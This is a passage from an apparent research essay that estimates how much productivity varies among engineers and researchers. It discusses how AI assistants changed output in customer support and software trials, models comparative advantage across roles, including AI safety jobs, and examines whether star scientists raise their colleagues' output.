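Task times measure how quickly people build what someone else has specified. In many engineering jobs, deciding what to build matters more. Cook (2009), in *Why programmers are not paid in proportion to their productivity*, describes a good programmer as someone who may stare into space for a few minutes and then recognise a problem they have seen before. This can save weeks of work, but it barely shows up in a count of hours or code.

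Measuring programmers by how much code they write can reward the wrong person. In the 1968 experiment, the longest Algebra program had 6,137 machine instructions and the shortest had 1,050. Both solved the same problem, but counting instructions would give the programmer who wrote the longer one nearly six times the credit. Longer programs also usually take more effort to check and change.

Time is also a poor measure of how well someone reviews. Prechelt found that people varied little in how long they took to look for defects in other people's work, and suggested that differences in skill showed up mostly in the quality of the reviews. Two engineers might each spend an hour on a review, and only one of them might find the serious mistake.

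Avoided failures are even harder to count. Suppose an engineer spends an extra week on a design and removes a 10% chance of a fault that would set ten colleagues back a month each. The extra week saves about four weeks of work on average, but a measure of speed would make the engineer look slow. Dependency counts also miss this, because other people may adopt a convenient package long before its faults appear. They also leave out private software, including most of what engineers write inside companies.

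### A range for σ

The available estimates describe quite different things:

| Measure | Approximate σ | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting speed, 20 professionals on five tasks | 0.36 | Very small sample |
| Lasting speed, 494 programmers on ten tasks | 0.47 | Short exercises with clear instructions |
| Time on one task, typical of 61 experiments | 0.5 | Mostly students; includes task-to-task variation |
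| Speed on a 41-hour project, 16 professionals | 0.52 | One project and a very small sample |
| Tasks completed over 12 years at one company | 1.2–1.4 | Includes differences in time worked and size of tasks |

A reasonable range for σ in engineering is 0.4 to 0.8, with 0.5 as a central estimate. At 0.5, an engineer at the 90th percentile would produce about 1.9 times as much as the median engineer, and the full range gives 1.7 to 2.8 times. Evidence from repeated tasks supports the lower end fairly well. The upper end is a judgement that allows for hard problems, design choices and work that others can't finish, because no study has measured lasting differences in all of these together. Estimates of how rare star engineers are depend heavily on σ. If σ is 0.8, about one engineer in 500 is at least ten times as productive as the median, compared with one in two million if σ is 0.47.

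The central estimate for engineers is lower than the 0.6 to 0.85 for researchers, but that doesn't show engineers are more equal. The researchers' figures come from career totals, which also reflect funding, colleagues and years of work, while most of the engineers' figures come from people working alone on identical tasks. When Li and colleagues adjusted researchers' publication rates for their collaborators, someone at the 90th percentile had only 1.5 times the median rate, slightly less than the 1.8 times for programmers over ten exercises. The programmers' totals in Bryan's data were also more unequal than physicists' career totals of papers.

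## Do AI tools narrow or widen the differences between people?

Most of the figures on unequal output come from people who worked without AI tools. By 2025, 84% of professional developers had adopted AI coding assistants or wanted to, according to a survey cited in the research review *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026). The older values of σ may therefore be too high or too low for people working now.

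AI may supply skills that weak performers lack, which would bring them closer to strong ones. Or it may carry out whatever instructions people give it, which would multiply the output of those who choose good tasks and notice bad results. Ibrahim and Zaki set out both predictions, then tested them on open-source careers and found no detectable change.

AI tools can widen or narrow the differences between people, depending on which steps of the work they take over. Suppose two researchers each need eight weeks to carry out a project, but one needs another week to choose it and check the results, and the other needs four. They finish a project every 9 and 12 weeks, so the first is 1.3 times as productive as the second. If AI cuts the eight weeks to one, they take 2 and 5 weeks, and the ratio rises to 2.5. Now suppose both need one week to choose and check, but one takes 4 weeks to carry out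 the project and the other takes 12. The ratio is then 2.6, and a tool that lets both carry out the project in one week makes them equally productive.

Shockley's hurdles work in a similar way. Eight independent hurdles with a log spread of 0.30 each give a σ of 0.85. If AI made everyone equally good at four of them, σ would fall to 0.60, and the other four would account for all the remaining differences.

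People also differ in how much they gain from AI. If τ (tau) is the log spread of those gains, and c is the correlation between a person's log gain and their earlier log performance, then

new σ² = σ² + τ² + 2cστ.

A tool that doubles everyone's output has a τ of 0 and leaves σ unchanged. If gains vary but are unrelated to earlier performance, σ rises. σ falls only if c is below −τ/(2σ). With a σ of 0.5 and a τ of 0.35, c would have to be below −0.35. Weak performers can therefore gain more on average even while differences between people grow, because some people at every level gain far more than others.

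### Customer support

The clearest evidence that AI tools narrow differences between people comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support workers at a business software company. The company introduced an AI assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, mostly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. The assistant suggested replies during live chats, and workers could edit or ignore them.

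Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. Those in the bottom fifth by earlier performance improved by 36%. The top fifth had no significant gain, and their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly. If productivity is log-normal and the gains fall steadily with skill, this would reduce σ by at most about 0.11, which is a large reduction for a medium-complexity job with a σ of 0.3.

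The assistant's training helps explain why weaker workers gained most. Its developer trained it on past chats and gave extra weight to those of top performers, so it could pass on methods the best workers already used. New workers with the assistant did as well after two months as those without it did after more than six. When technical faults cut off the suggestions, workers still finished chats faster than they had before getting the assistant, so some of what they learned seems to have lasted. However, outages were rare and these estimates are noisy.

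Managers decided who got the assistant and when, so the main comparison wasn't random. But a pilot that randomly assigned the assistant to about half of roughly 50 workers gave similar results. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also checked whether weak performers had improved only because they were recovering from a bad spell, and found that productivity rose at all skill levels.

A larger randomised trial found that top performers got worse. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,940 recently hired support workers at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. For four weeks in January and February 2024, the company gave a random 2,895 of them an AI assistant that diagnosed customers' problems and proposed solutions. The average customer rating rose by 0.81 on a five-point scale for the bottom fifth of workers and fell by 0.28 for the top fifth. Customers of the top fifth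 also became slightly more likely to return with the same problem within three days.

Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant disrupted top performers' routines. Workers handled several chats at once, and top performers who used the assistant spent more time away from each chat and replied more slowly. Top performers didn't seem to rely on the assistant too much. They used its suggestions in 18% of chats, compared with 39% for the bottom fifth, and its diagnoses were about equally consistent with the final record for both groups.

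The sizes of these changes are uncertain. The effects on ratings for the five groups average about 0.16 points, if we count the one that wasn't statistically significant as zero, but the effect for all workers together was 0.04. Different numbers of ratings in each group could explain part of this gap. So could regression to the mean, since some workers probably entered the bottom fifth through bad luck and the top fifth through good luck. Comparing workers who had the assistant with workers in the same fifth who didn't would remove that problem, as long as the calculation allows each fifth its own trend over time.

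Support work also differs from research in ways that make AI more likely to narrow the differences between people. Many customers have the same problems, and an experienced colleague usually knows the answer. An AI assistant can copy that answer, which it can't do for a research problem that nobody has solved. These studies are therefore better evidence about how AI spreads known methods than about how it helps people find new ones.

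### Software developers

The evidence for narrowing is weaker among programmers. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three randomised trials from 2022 and 2023, covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an electronics manufacturer. The trials tested GitHub Copilot, which then mainly suggested the next few lines of code. Developers who used it completed 26% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code that colleagues review), though the 95% range is wide, from about 6% to 46%.

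Only the Microsoft data allowed Cui and colleagues to compare different kinds of developers:

| Microsoft developers | Increase in pull requests, lower group | Increase in pull requests, higher group |
|---|---|---|
| By time at the company | 39% | 13% |
| By seniority | 40% | 7% |
| By earlier output | 33% | 24% |

Chance could explain any of these three differences. The split by earlier output is the most relevant to σ, but its gap is the smallest and, even if real, would reduce σ by only about 0.04. The larger gaps by time at the company and seniority suggest that Copilot may have helped newcomers more than it helped weak programmers in general. More of the longer-serving developers also tried Copilot and then stopped using it, which could make their gains look smaller.

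Strong performers sometimes gain more from AI. Cui and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Otis and colleagues in which the most productive entrepreneurs benefited most. One plausible reason is that an entrepreneur has to decide which advice to follow, while a support worker often needs only a correct reply. Choosing a research project is more like the entrepreneur's problem.

AI at first seemed to slow down very experienced developers. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI, and tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% range 2% to 39%).

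A second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) estimates that tasks in this trial took 18% less time with AI for ten developers from the original group (range 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for 47 new developers (range 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include no effect.

These estimates are probably too low, because some developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants also held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it, and one completed none of the tasks that METR assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have added to the problem. The trial is even less reliable as a measure of how much gains vary, because it probably lost the people and tasks with the largest gains.

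Trials of this kind also can't easily separate a person's skill from the kind of code they work on. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, suggests that AI speeds up work on new code but helps much less, or even slows people down, on large, established projects. None of the studies reviewed was designed to test this. If this is right, experts may gain less partly because they more often maintain established projects, and an expert who starts a new project could gain as much as anyone.

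The results also depend on how productivity is measured. Wittig and colleagues found 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes, though a typical study uses about five. Opinions about AI assistants were mostly positive, while objective and statistically tested results included many more neutral and negative findings. Counting completed tasks can also make people look more equal than they are, because AI may help a weak engineer complete as many changes as a strong one even if the strong engineer chooses more useful changes.

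### Directing AI agents

The tools in most of these experiments suggested text or code that a person accepted or rejected. Newer tools include AI agents, which can read a whole project, change files, run tests and continue until they finish a task or get stuck. People who use agents spend less time writing code and more time assigning and checking work.

From February to April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers and researchers, about how much AI had changed their work. The median respondent said it made them about three times as fast. METR also asked in three ways how much AI had increased the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Speed and value differ because people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. A researcher might use it to build an interactive display of their data in an hour instead of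 days, but the display may add little to the project.

Respondents who used AI more or had more experience with it reported larger gains in value. This could mean that using AI well is a separate skill, which would add to the differences between people. But people who gain more from AI also have more reason to use it. Self-reports are also unreliable. In the 2025 trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points. METR examined seven respondents who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

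Evidence from inside AI companies also doesn't show whether the best engineers gain more than the rest. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers in late 2025, and they reported a 50% increase in productivity, but that figure is an average.

Some developers now direct large numbers of agents. Michels and colleagues describe one who ran about 100 at once on a single project without stopping to read their code. In another case, three developers used about 100 agents to review every proposed change and reported problem, at a cost of $1.3 million in 30 days. That is about $435,000 per developer, far more than most people could spend. Differences in output may therefore come to depend more on access to money and computing, much as professors' output already depends on the size of their research groups.

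Agents also make checking more important. Michels and colleagues cite data from software teams whose code-review time rose by 441%. They also describe how Daniel Stenberg, the creator of the widely used data-transfer program curl, closed a scheme that rewarded people for reporting security flaws, because worthless AI-generated reports were taking up too much of the maintainers' time. Yet he also said that skilled people were using AI to find serious flaws that no earlier tool had found. Here AI helped careful people contribute more and careless people create more work for others, a difference that a count of reports would not show.

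### How long older estimates will last

Differences seem to be shrinking in skills that AI can supply directly, such as knowing standard solutions and writing routine replies or clearly specified code. The support studies are good evidence for this, and the Copilot trials are weak evidence for it. Differences probably matter more in choosing problems, noticing mistakes and dividing work among agents, but the evidence for that is mostly surveys and individual cases.

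The programming exercises behind the σ of 0.47 are especially likely to be out of date. They gave people short tasks with clear instructions, the kind of work AI now does most easily. A similar test today would mostly measure the AI's ability if people were allowed to use it, and would otherwise measure skills that make up a shrinking part of the job.

Career totals may remain useful for longer because they also depend on which problems researchers chose. But paper counts will become less informative as AI makes papers easier to write. In an extreme case, if AI made every physicist in Sinatra's data write the same number of papers without changing how well cited each paper is, the σ for career citations would fall from 0.85 to 0.46, the spread in Q alone.

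For engineers, 0.5 is still a reasonable central estimate of σ, but the range should widen from 0.4–0.8 to 0.3–1.0. The lower end allows for a reduction of 0.1, similar to the one in customer support. The upper end allows for gains that have a log spread of 0.6 and are unrelated to earlier performance. An engineer at the 90th percentile would then produce between 1.5 and 3.6 times as much as the median engineer. The range for σ is a judgement, because existing trials report average gains for groups and not how much gains vary between individuals.

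A larger σ wouldn't necessarily make it more valuable to choose a job by fit. Suppose σ is 0.5 and a forecast has a predictive correlation, r, of 0.4. If gains from AI tools have a log spread of 0.35 and are unrelated to both the forecast and earlier performance, σ rises to 0.61. But r falls to 0.33, because the forecast doesn't predict who gains more from AI. The log spread of predicted performance, rσ, stays at 0.20, so a person forecast to be at the 90th percentile can still expect to produce about 1.3 times as much as someone forecast to be at the median.

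If weaker performers gain more from AI, predicted differences shrink. If gains fell with skill as steeply as they might have in the first support study, that ratio would drop from about 1.3 to 1.2. AI would increase predicted differences only if an adviser could tell in advance who will use it well, or if the people already predicted to do best gained more from it.

Any estimate of how much AI helps is likely to be out of date within about a year. The developers in both METR trials worked more slowly with AI in early 2025 but probably faster with it later that year. In METR's survey, the median respondent thought that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. Someone judging their own fit should therefore give most weight to work done with current tools, especially work in which they chose the problem and checked the result themselves.

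## How much would the same person's output differ between roles?

Every value of σ so far measures how much output varies between people doing the same kind of work, so it can't show how much one person would gain by choosing one role over another. Suppose one person produces four times the median in both research and policy, and another produces the median in both. Their output differs by a factor of four in either job, but neither person is better suited to one job than to the other.

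How much one person's performance varies between roles depends on the cross-role correlation, ρ, the correlation between people's log performance in one role and in another. If ρ is close to 1, the best researchers would also be among the best policy advisers. If it is 0, an excellent researcher would be no more likely than anyone else to be an excellent policy adviser.

### Roy's hunters and fishermen

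The economist A. D. Roy described the standard model of this choice in 1951. In it, everyone in a village either hunts or fishes, whichever earns them more. According to the lecture notes *Roy Model Simple Case*, the outcome depends on how widely each skill varies, how the two skills correlate, the technology people use and what buyers want.

Suppose the median villager could earn 10 coins a day by either fishing or hunting. Someone who could earn 30 by fishing and 20 by hunting should fish, even though they are also an excellent hunter. Someone who could earn 5 by fishing and 8 by hunting should hunt, even though most people could hunt better. Economists call this choosing by comparative advantage.

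The model also explains why it is hard to learn how people would have done in the job they didn't take. Even if fishermen earn more than hunters on average, a hunter might not earn more by fishing, since many hunters may hunt because they fish badly. Likewise, comparing the average researcher with the average policy adviser doesn't show how the same person would do in each role.

People can have a comparative advantage even if the same people are best at everything. Suppose ρ is 1 and σ is 0.85 in research and 0.5 in engineering. Someone one standard deviation above the median would produce 2.3 times the median in research but only 1.6 times the median in engineering. Someone one standard deviation below the median would produce 43% of the median in research and 61% in engineering. Strong all-rounders therefore have a comparative advantage in the more unequal role, and weak all-rounders have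 one in the more equal role.

*The Empirical Content of the Roy Model* (Honore and Heckman, 1990) shows that when skills are log-normal, earnings are more equal if people choose jobs by comparative advantage than if they are assigned at random, because people who are bad at one activity can often do the other. Suppose the standard deviation of log skill is 1 in both roles (σ = 1), skill in one role is uncorrelated with skill in the other (ρ = 0), and the median person earns the same in each. Letting everyone take their better role then reduces the standard deviation of log earnings from 1 to 0.83.

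### The size of the gap

Heckman (2023), in *Overview*, a set of lecture slides, describes the log-normal version of Roy's model using the variance of each log skill and the covariance between them. The gap between one person's two log performances is a difference, and the variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. The covariance is ρσ₁σ₂, so the log gap has a standard deviation of

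√(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

Half of a bell curve lies within 0.67 standard deviations of its centre, so the median gap is the exponential of 0.67 times the standard deviation of the difference in log output. If σ is 1 in both roles and ρ is 0.5, that standard deviation is √(1 + 1 − 1) = 1, and the median gap is exp(0.67), or about 2. Half of all people would then do at least about twice as well in one role as in the other, relative to the median in each role.

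| Cross-role correlation ρ | σ = 0.5 in both roles | σ = 0.85 and 0.5 | σ = 0.85 in both roles | σ = 1 in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

When ρ is 0 and σ is the same in both roles, one person's performances in the two roles differ as much as those of two people picked at random from the same role. As ρ rises, the log gap shrinks in proportion to √(1 − ρ), which falls slowly at first. At a ρ of 0.8, the gap is still 45% as large as at a ρ of 0, so the choice of role stops mattering only when ρ is very close to 1.

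### Researchers who teach

Academics are useful for estimating ρ because many do two quite different jobs and leave records of both. *The relationship between research and teaching* (Hattie and Marsh, 1996) combined 498 correlations from 58 studies. The average correlation between the quality of people's research and of their teaching was only 0.06, and it didn't depend on the type of university, the field or the measures used.

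Many academics refused to believe this, and one told interviewers that the study was "total twaddle and rubbish". A more serious objection is that people who are good at teaching may tend to be good at research too, but the link is hidden because time spent on one leaves less for the other, as Marsh had earlier suggested. If so, the measured correlation would understate how similarly someone would perform in two full-time jobs they were choosing between.

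*One Journey to Unravel the Relationship Between Research and Teaching* (Hattie and Marsh, 2004) tested this explanation on 182 academics at one university. Those who spent more time on teaching did spend less on research, with a correlation of −0.33. But academics' ratings of their own research and teaching ability correlated at only 0.10, and their student ratings correlated at 0.03 with their number of publications. Those who spent more time on teaching also didn't get better student ratings, so a shortage of time probably wasn't hiding a strong link between research and teaching ability.

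The true correlation could still be somewhat higher than 0.06. Student ratings and paper counts are imperfect measures, and if each correlated at only 0.7 with real performance, a true correlation of 0.12 would be measured as about 0.06. Universities also try to hire people who can both teach and do research, so someone with a weak research record may get hired only because they teach well. This lowers the correlation among those hired.

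A correlation of zero between research and teaching means that about one academic in 100 is still in the top tenth at both, while nine in 100 are in the top tenth at research but not at teaching.

### Salespeople who become managers

A promotion often changes the job as much as a change of career would. The Peter Principle is the idea that firms promote people for being good at their current job rather than for being likely to manage well. In *Promotions and the Peter Principle*, Benson, Li and Shue (2019) studied 38,843 sales workers at 131 American firms between 2005 and 2011, of whom 1,553 became managers. They judged each manager by how much workers' sales changed when those workers joined or left the manager's team, so a manager got no credit for inheriting a strong team.

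Workers who sold twice as much as a colleague were about 32% more likely to get promoted in a given month. But among those who became managers, someone who had sold twice as much as another led a team whose members each sold 6.1% less. Earlier sales explained 1.7% of the variance in managers' performance, which implies a correlation of about −0.13.

This doesn't show that good salespeople generally make bad managers, because nobody can observe how the other 37,000 workers would have performed as managers. A firm that promotes a weak salesperson probably has some other reason to expect a good manager. If firms knew everyone's managerial ability exactly and promoted the 4% of workers with the highest combined score for selling and managing, a correlation of 0.7 among all workers would become about −0.15 among the new managers. Real firms know much less, so selection probably distorts the correlation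 less, but the observed −0.13 is compatible with a positive ρ.

To check whether firms were favouring top sellers, Benson and colleagues looked at workers who became managers only because their firm happened to be promoting many people that month. Among these borderline cases, those from the bottom third by sales became much better managers than those from the top third. Firms were therefore holding their best salespeople to a lower standard. The researchers estimate that choosing people only for how well they would manage would have improved managers' performance by 30%. Favouring top sellers may still have been sensible, since the hope of promotion gives everyone a reason to sell more.

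Experience of working with colleagues may have been a better guide to success as a manager than sales were. New managers who had shared credit for sales with more colleagues tended to lead more successful teams, although the estimate is imprecise. The correlation between sharing credit and sales was only 0.19, so many of the best sellers had little of this experience. For someone considering a different role, success at the parts of their current job that resemble the new one is probably a better guide than their overall record.

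### The same role at another employer

Moving to another employer is a smaller change than moving to another role, but it can still affect performance. *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004) followed 1,052 star stock analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. Stars were analysts whom investors ranked among the best in an annual magazine poll. Those who changed banks usually kept the same industry, clients and city, so the bank was the main thing that changed. In the year after moving, 46% of them did poorly, and performance fell by about 20% on average.

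The fall in their performance depended on where they went. *Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) found that it lasted at least five years overall, but only two years for analysts who moved between equally capable firms. Analysts who joined better firms or took colleagues with them had no significant decline. This fits the evidence that part of a professor's output comes from their university and research group. Groysberg also reports in *Transferable skills?* (2011) that female stars often performed as well after a move as before. He thinks they had relied less on their old firm's internal networks and chose new employers more carefully.

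Some of the decline could have other causes. People get job offers after unusually good years, and the next year is likely to be worse wherever they work. Analysts who moved to weaker firms may already have been getting worse. And because investors' votes decide the rankings, moving to a less prominent bank could lower an analyst's rank without making their research worse.

Surgeons provide a cleaner comparison, because many operate at several hospitals in the same period. *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (Huckman and Pisano, 2006) found that the death rate among a heart surgeon's patients at a hospital fell with the number of operations the surgeon had recently done there, but not significantly with the number done elsewhere. Familiarity with colleagues may be one reason. *Team-Specific Human Capital and Team Performance* (Chen, 2020) studied two heart procedures and found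 that deaths within 30 days were 10–13% lower when the doctors had one standard deviation more experience of working together.

These studies don't measure ρ, because the analysts and surgeons stayed in the same role. But they suggest that a person's first few months in a new job will often make them look like a worse fit than they are. A disappointing start after changing both role and employer is especially hard to interpret.

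### What trying several roles adds

Someone who can try several roles and keep the best one gains more the less the roles have in common. For roles with the same σ, and the same ρ between every pair, the typical gain over picking one at random is

exp(σ × √(1 − ρ) × m).

Here m is how far above average the best of several random draws from a bell curve tends to be, in standard deviations. It is 0.56 for two draws, 0.85 for three and 1.16 for five. With a σ of 1, this gives the following gains:

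| Roles tried | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 times | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 3 | 2.3 times | 1.8 times | 1.5 times |
| 5 | 3.2 times | 2.3 times | 1.7 times |

Trying a second role raises output the most. If ρ is 0.5, trying two roles instead of one raises typical output by half, and trying a third role raises it by another 22%.

These figures assume a trial reveals exactly how good someone would be in a role. If trial results correlate at only 0.5 with the part of performance that is specific to each role, the logarithm of the gain halves. The gain from trying three roles with a ρ of 0.5 then falls from 1.8 to about 1.3 times.

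*Making the Invisible Hand Visible* (Minni, 2025) provides evidence that real workers benefit from finding a better role. It uses ten years of records on 200,000 office workers and 30,000 managers at a consumer goods company with offices in more than 100 countries. Minni classed about a quarter of the managers as good because the company had first promoted them unusually young. The company regularly moved managers between teams, so workers got a new manager without choosing one. Minni compared workers who went from an ordinary manager to a good one with workers who went from one ordinary manager to another.

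Seven years later, the workers who had gained a good manager had made 40% more sideways moves within the company, such as from customer service to logistics, and earned 13% more. After three years, field sales staff also sold about a third of a standard deviation more, though this estimate was borderline statistically significant. Losing a good manager didn't reverse the gains, as we would expect if the manager had helped people find better jobs rather than just pushed them to work harder. Younger workers gained the most.

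Minni attributes 64% of the pay gain, or about 8% of pay, to sideways moves. Workers with good managers made only one extra move for every ten people, so if the extra moves alone explained this gain, each would have to raise pay by about 80%. More plausibly, good managers also helped people choose better moves. Spread over all the moves these workers made, about 35 for every 100 people, the gain would be at least 24% per move. Part of the gain may instead have come from managers moving people they were already preparing for promotion.

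A gain of about 24% is similar to what the formula predicts for ordinary professional work. With a σ of 0.45 and a ρ of 0.5, choosing the better of two roles raises typical output by about 20%. But pay and output can differ, so this is only a rough check on the formula.

People who are new to work seem to know little about which jobs suit them. *Mismatch of Talent* (Fredriksson, Hensvik and Skans, 2018) measured how well Swedish recruits matched their jobs by comparing their talents with those of long-serving colleagues doing the same work, on the assumption that people who stay in a job for a long time tend to suit it. Inexperienced recruits started on the same pay whether or not they were a good match, so employers probably couldn't tell either. Badly matched beginners later left more often and got smaller pay rises. Experienced recruits started on lower pay if they were a poor match, and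 mismatch affected them less afterwards.

Fredriksson and colleagues also found that most learning about whether a job is a good match happens within a year. Someone who produced nothing during a trial year of a 20-year career would make up the loss if the trial raised their output over the other 19 years by a little more than 5%. 80,000 Hours suggests trying shorter tests first, starting with a few hours of reading and conversations with people in the field, then doing a project lasting one to four weeks, before committing to an internship or a degree.

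### How much general ability matters

The main reason to expect a high ρ is that some qualities help in almost every job. In a table of hiring methods that 80,000 Hours reproduces, tests of general intelligence and tests of integrity each correlate at 0.31 with job performance, tests of emotional intelligence at 0.30 and tests of conscientiousness at 0.25. Benson and colleagues also cite research in which general skills strongly predicted executives' performance.

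Correlations of this size don't by themselves imply a high ρ. If intelligence correlates at 0.31 with performance in each of two jobs, and the jobs have nothing else in common, ρ is only 0.31 × 0.31, or about 0.10. If conscientiousness is unrelated to intelligence, it adds another 0.06. All four traits together give a ρ of about 0.34 if they are unrelated to one another, and less if they overlap.

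The real figure could be higher for several reasons. Employers' ratings of performance contain errors, which make every trait look less important. People also have useful general qualities that these tests don't measure well, such as energy, good judgement and the ability to work with others. And similar jobs require some of the same specific skills. But Nichols found that the same programmers' rankings changed a great deal between short exercises, so the correlation between people's performance on even very similar tasks isn't close to 1.

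General ability may also vary less among the people who could realistically get a job in AI safety. If employers interview only very able and conscientious people, those qualities explain less of the differences among them, and particular strengths explain more. So if ρ were 0.5 in the whole population, it could be noticeably lower among candidates for a research job.

A test of general ability is also not much help in choosing between roles, even if it predicts performance well, because a high score raises the forecast for all of them. Tests of job knowledge, which correlate at 0.40 with performance, and work samples, which correlate at 0.33, are more useful, but some of their predictive power also comes from general ability. The predictive correlation, r, is therefore probably lower for the difference between a person's performance in two roles than for their performance in either one.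 This matters because the decision rule depends on differences that a person can predict.

### Which AI safety roles share skills?

Nobody seems to have measured ρ between AI safety roles. The values below are judgements based on what people do in each job, the low correlation between teaching and research, and the general traits that help in most work. They apply to people who could plausibly do either job.

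| Pair of roles | Skills they share | Skills that differ | Judged ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research engineering and experimental research | Programming, running experiments, noticing faulty results | Choosing questions, writing papers | 0.6–0.8 |
| Research engineering and information security | Programming, understanding how systems fail | Anticipating attackers, persuading colleagues to follow rules | 0.5–0.7 |
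| Experimental and theoretical research | Choosing problems, reading and explaining research | Programming in one, mathematical proof in the other | 0.4–0.6 |
| Technical research and policy | Analysis, clear writing | Negotiation, political timing, building relationships | 0.3–0.5 |
| Doing research and managing researchers | Judging which projects are promising | Hiring, coaching, delegating | 0.2–0.5 |
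| Technical research and operations | Reliability, solving practical problems | Handling many small tasks, budgets and staff | 0.1–0.4 |

If ρ is 0.7 and σ is 0.85 in research and 0.5 in engineering, the median person would do about 1.5 times as well in their better role as in the other. For research and policy, a ρ of 0.4 and a σ of 0.85 in both roles give a median gap of 1.9 times. But 0.85 may be too high for policy, and if σ were 0.5 in both roles, the gap would be only about 1.4 times.

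As AI takes over more programming, engineering and experimental research will probably become more alike, which would raise the correlation between them.

An engineer who already runs experiments can learn a lot from that work about their fit for experimental research, particularly if they have chosen some of the questions themselves. A researcher's papers are a much weaker guide to whether they would be good at operations or management. They would learn more by organising a conference or supervising an intern for a few months, and could do either without leaving research.

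## Do star researchers raise the output of the people around them?

Researchers change how much their colleagues get done by sharing ideas, criticising drafts, attracting good recruits or competing for the same jobs. Economists call this effect a spillover. A star researcher is someone whose output is far above that of their peers. Counting only a star's own papers understates the star's value if the star makes colleagues more productive, but overstates it if colleagues make the star more productive. In the second case, someone who would be an average independent researcher might achieve more by helping a star.

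Stars can choose able collaborators, so comparing people who work with stars to people who don't isn't enough to show whether stars raise their colleagues' output. Economists have instead studied deaths, dismissals and waves of emigration, which separate researchers from their colleagues for reasons largely unrelated to how well those colleagues were doing.

### When a star dies

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) measured how scientists' output changed after a star collaborator died suddenly. It started with 10,349 elite American life scientists, about 5% of the field, chosen for their citations, funding, patents or prizes. Of these, 112 died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. On average, they had published 140 papers and had 47 coauthors on the faculty of American medical schools. The study matched nearly all of these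 coauthors with similar scientists whose own star collaborator was still alive, then compared how the two groups' output changed, giving more weight to papers in highly cited journals.

After a star researcher died, their coauthors' output fell by about 8%, or by about 5% excluding papers written with the star. The decline took three or four years to become clear, and output didn't recover.

Each star had 47 coauthors, so a 5% loss per coauthor adds up to about as much independent work as 2.5 average coauthors produce.

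The coauthors seem to have lost a source of ideas more than a working partner. On average, they had last published with the star nine years earlier, and the output of those with recent joint papers didn't fall significantly more. But the quarter of coauthors whose topics overlapped most with the star's lost about 17% of their output, compared with 6–7% for the rest. Having worked at the same institution as the star made no clear difference, and neither did whether the star had sat on the panels that review applications for government research grants.

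Some of the loss may have been a loss of recognition. Betancourt, Jochem and Otner argue in *Standing on the shoulders of giants* that a star's status makes other scientists less uncertain about the quality of a coauthor's work, so they give it more attention. There is good evidence that names matter in this way. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, used to announce some proposals under the first author's name followed by "et al." A study of these announcements found that proposals did better when a famous author's name was visible than when "et al." hid it. Azoulay and colleagues also couldn't rule out that stars had helped their coauthors by influencing journal editors.

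### Stars who help and stars who don't

Productive scientists differ in how much time they spend helping others. *Reconceptualizing Stars* (Oettl, 2012) measured helpfulness by counting how often authors in *The Journal of Immunology* thanked a scientist at the end of a paper. Helpfulness was only weakly related to productivity, with a correlation of 0.17 between thanks and citations among immunologists in 1995.

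Oettl then studied the coauthors of 149 immunologists who died between 1978 and 2008. He classed the dead scientists as productive if they had ever been in the top 5% by both citations and publications, and as helpful if they had ever been in the top 20% by thanks received. He gave more weight to publications in highly cited journals, and excluded papers written with the dead scientist from the results.

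| Scientist who died | Number | Change in coauthors' output, compared with the death of a scientist who was neither |
|---|---|---|
| Productive and helpful | 35 | −16% |
| Helpful only | 28 | −14% |
| Productive only | 17 | No significant change |

Losing a helpful scientist with an ordinary publication record therefore hurt coauthors' work about as much as losing a helpful star. The quality of their papers fell, but the number they published didn't depend on which kind of scientist had died.

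The result for productive but unhelpful scientists is the least certain because it comes from only 17 deaths. When Oettl analysed this group separately, their coauthors' output rose by 12% after the deaths, perhaps because the coauthors had more time for other work. Thanks are also an imperfect measure of help, since some authors may thank a famous scientist out of politeness or to impress a reviewer. Unlike Azoulay and colleagues, Oettl couldn't limit his sample to sudden deaths, although the scientists' own output didn't fall before they died.

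### Colleagues in the same department

Working in the same building as a star seems to matter much less than working with one. In 1933, the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically suspect academics from German universities. *大学学部内での研究者間ピア効果* (Onozuka, 2012), a Japanese summary of research on these dismissals, reports that universities lost 13% to 18% of their researchers within two years. Some departments lost more than half and others lost nobody, even within the same university. The dismissed researchers had better research records than average, and several had won Nobel prizes.

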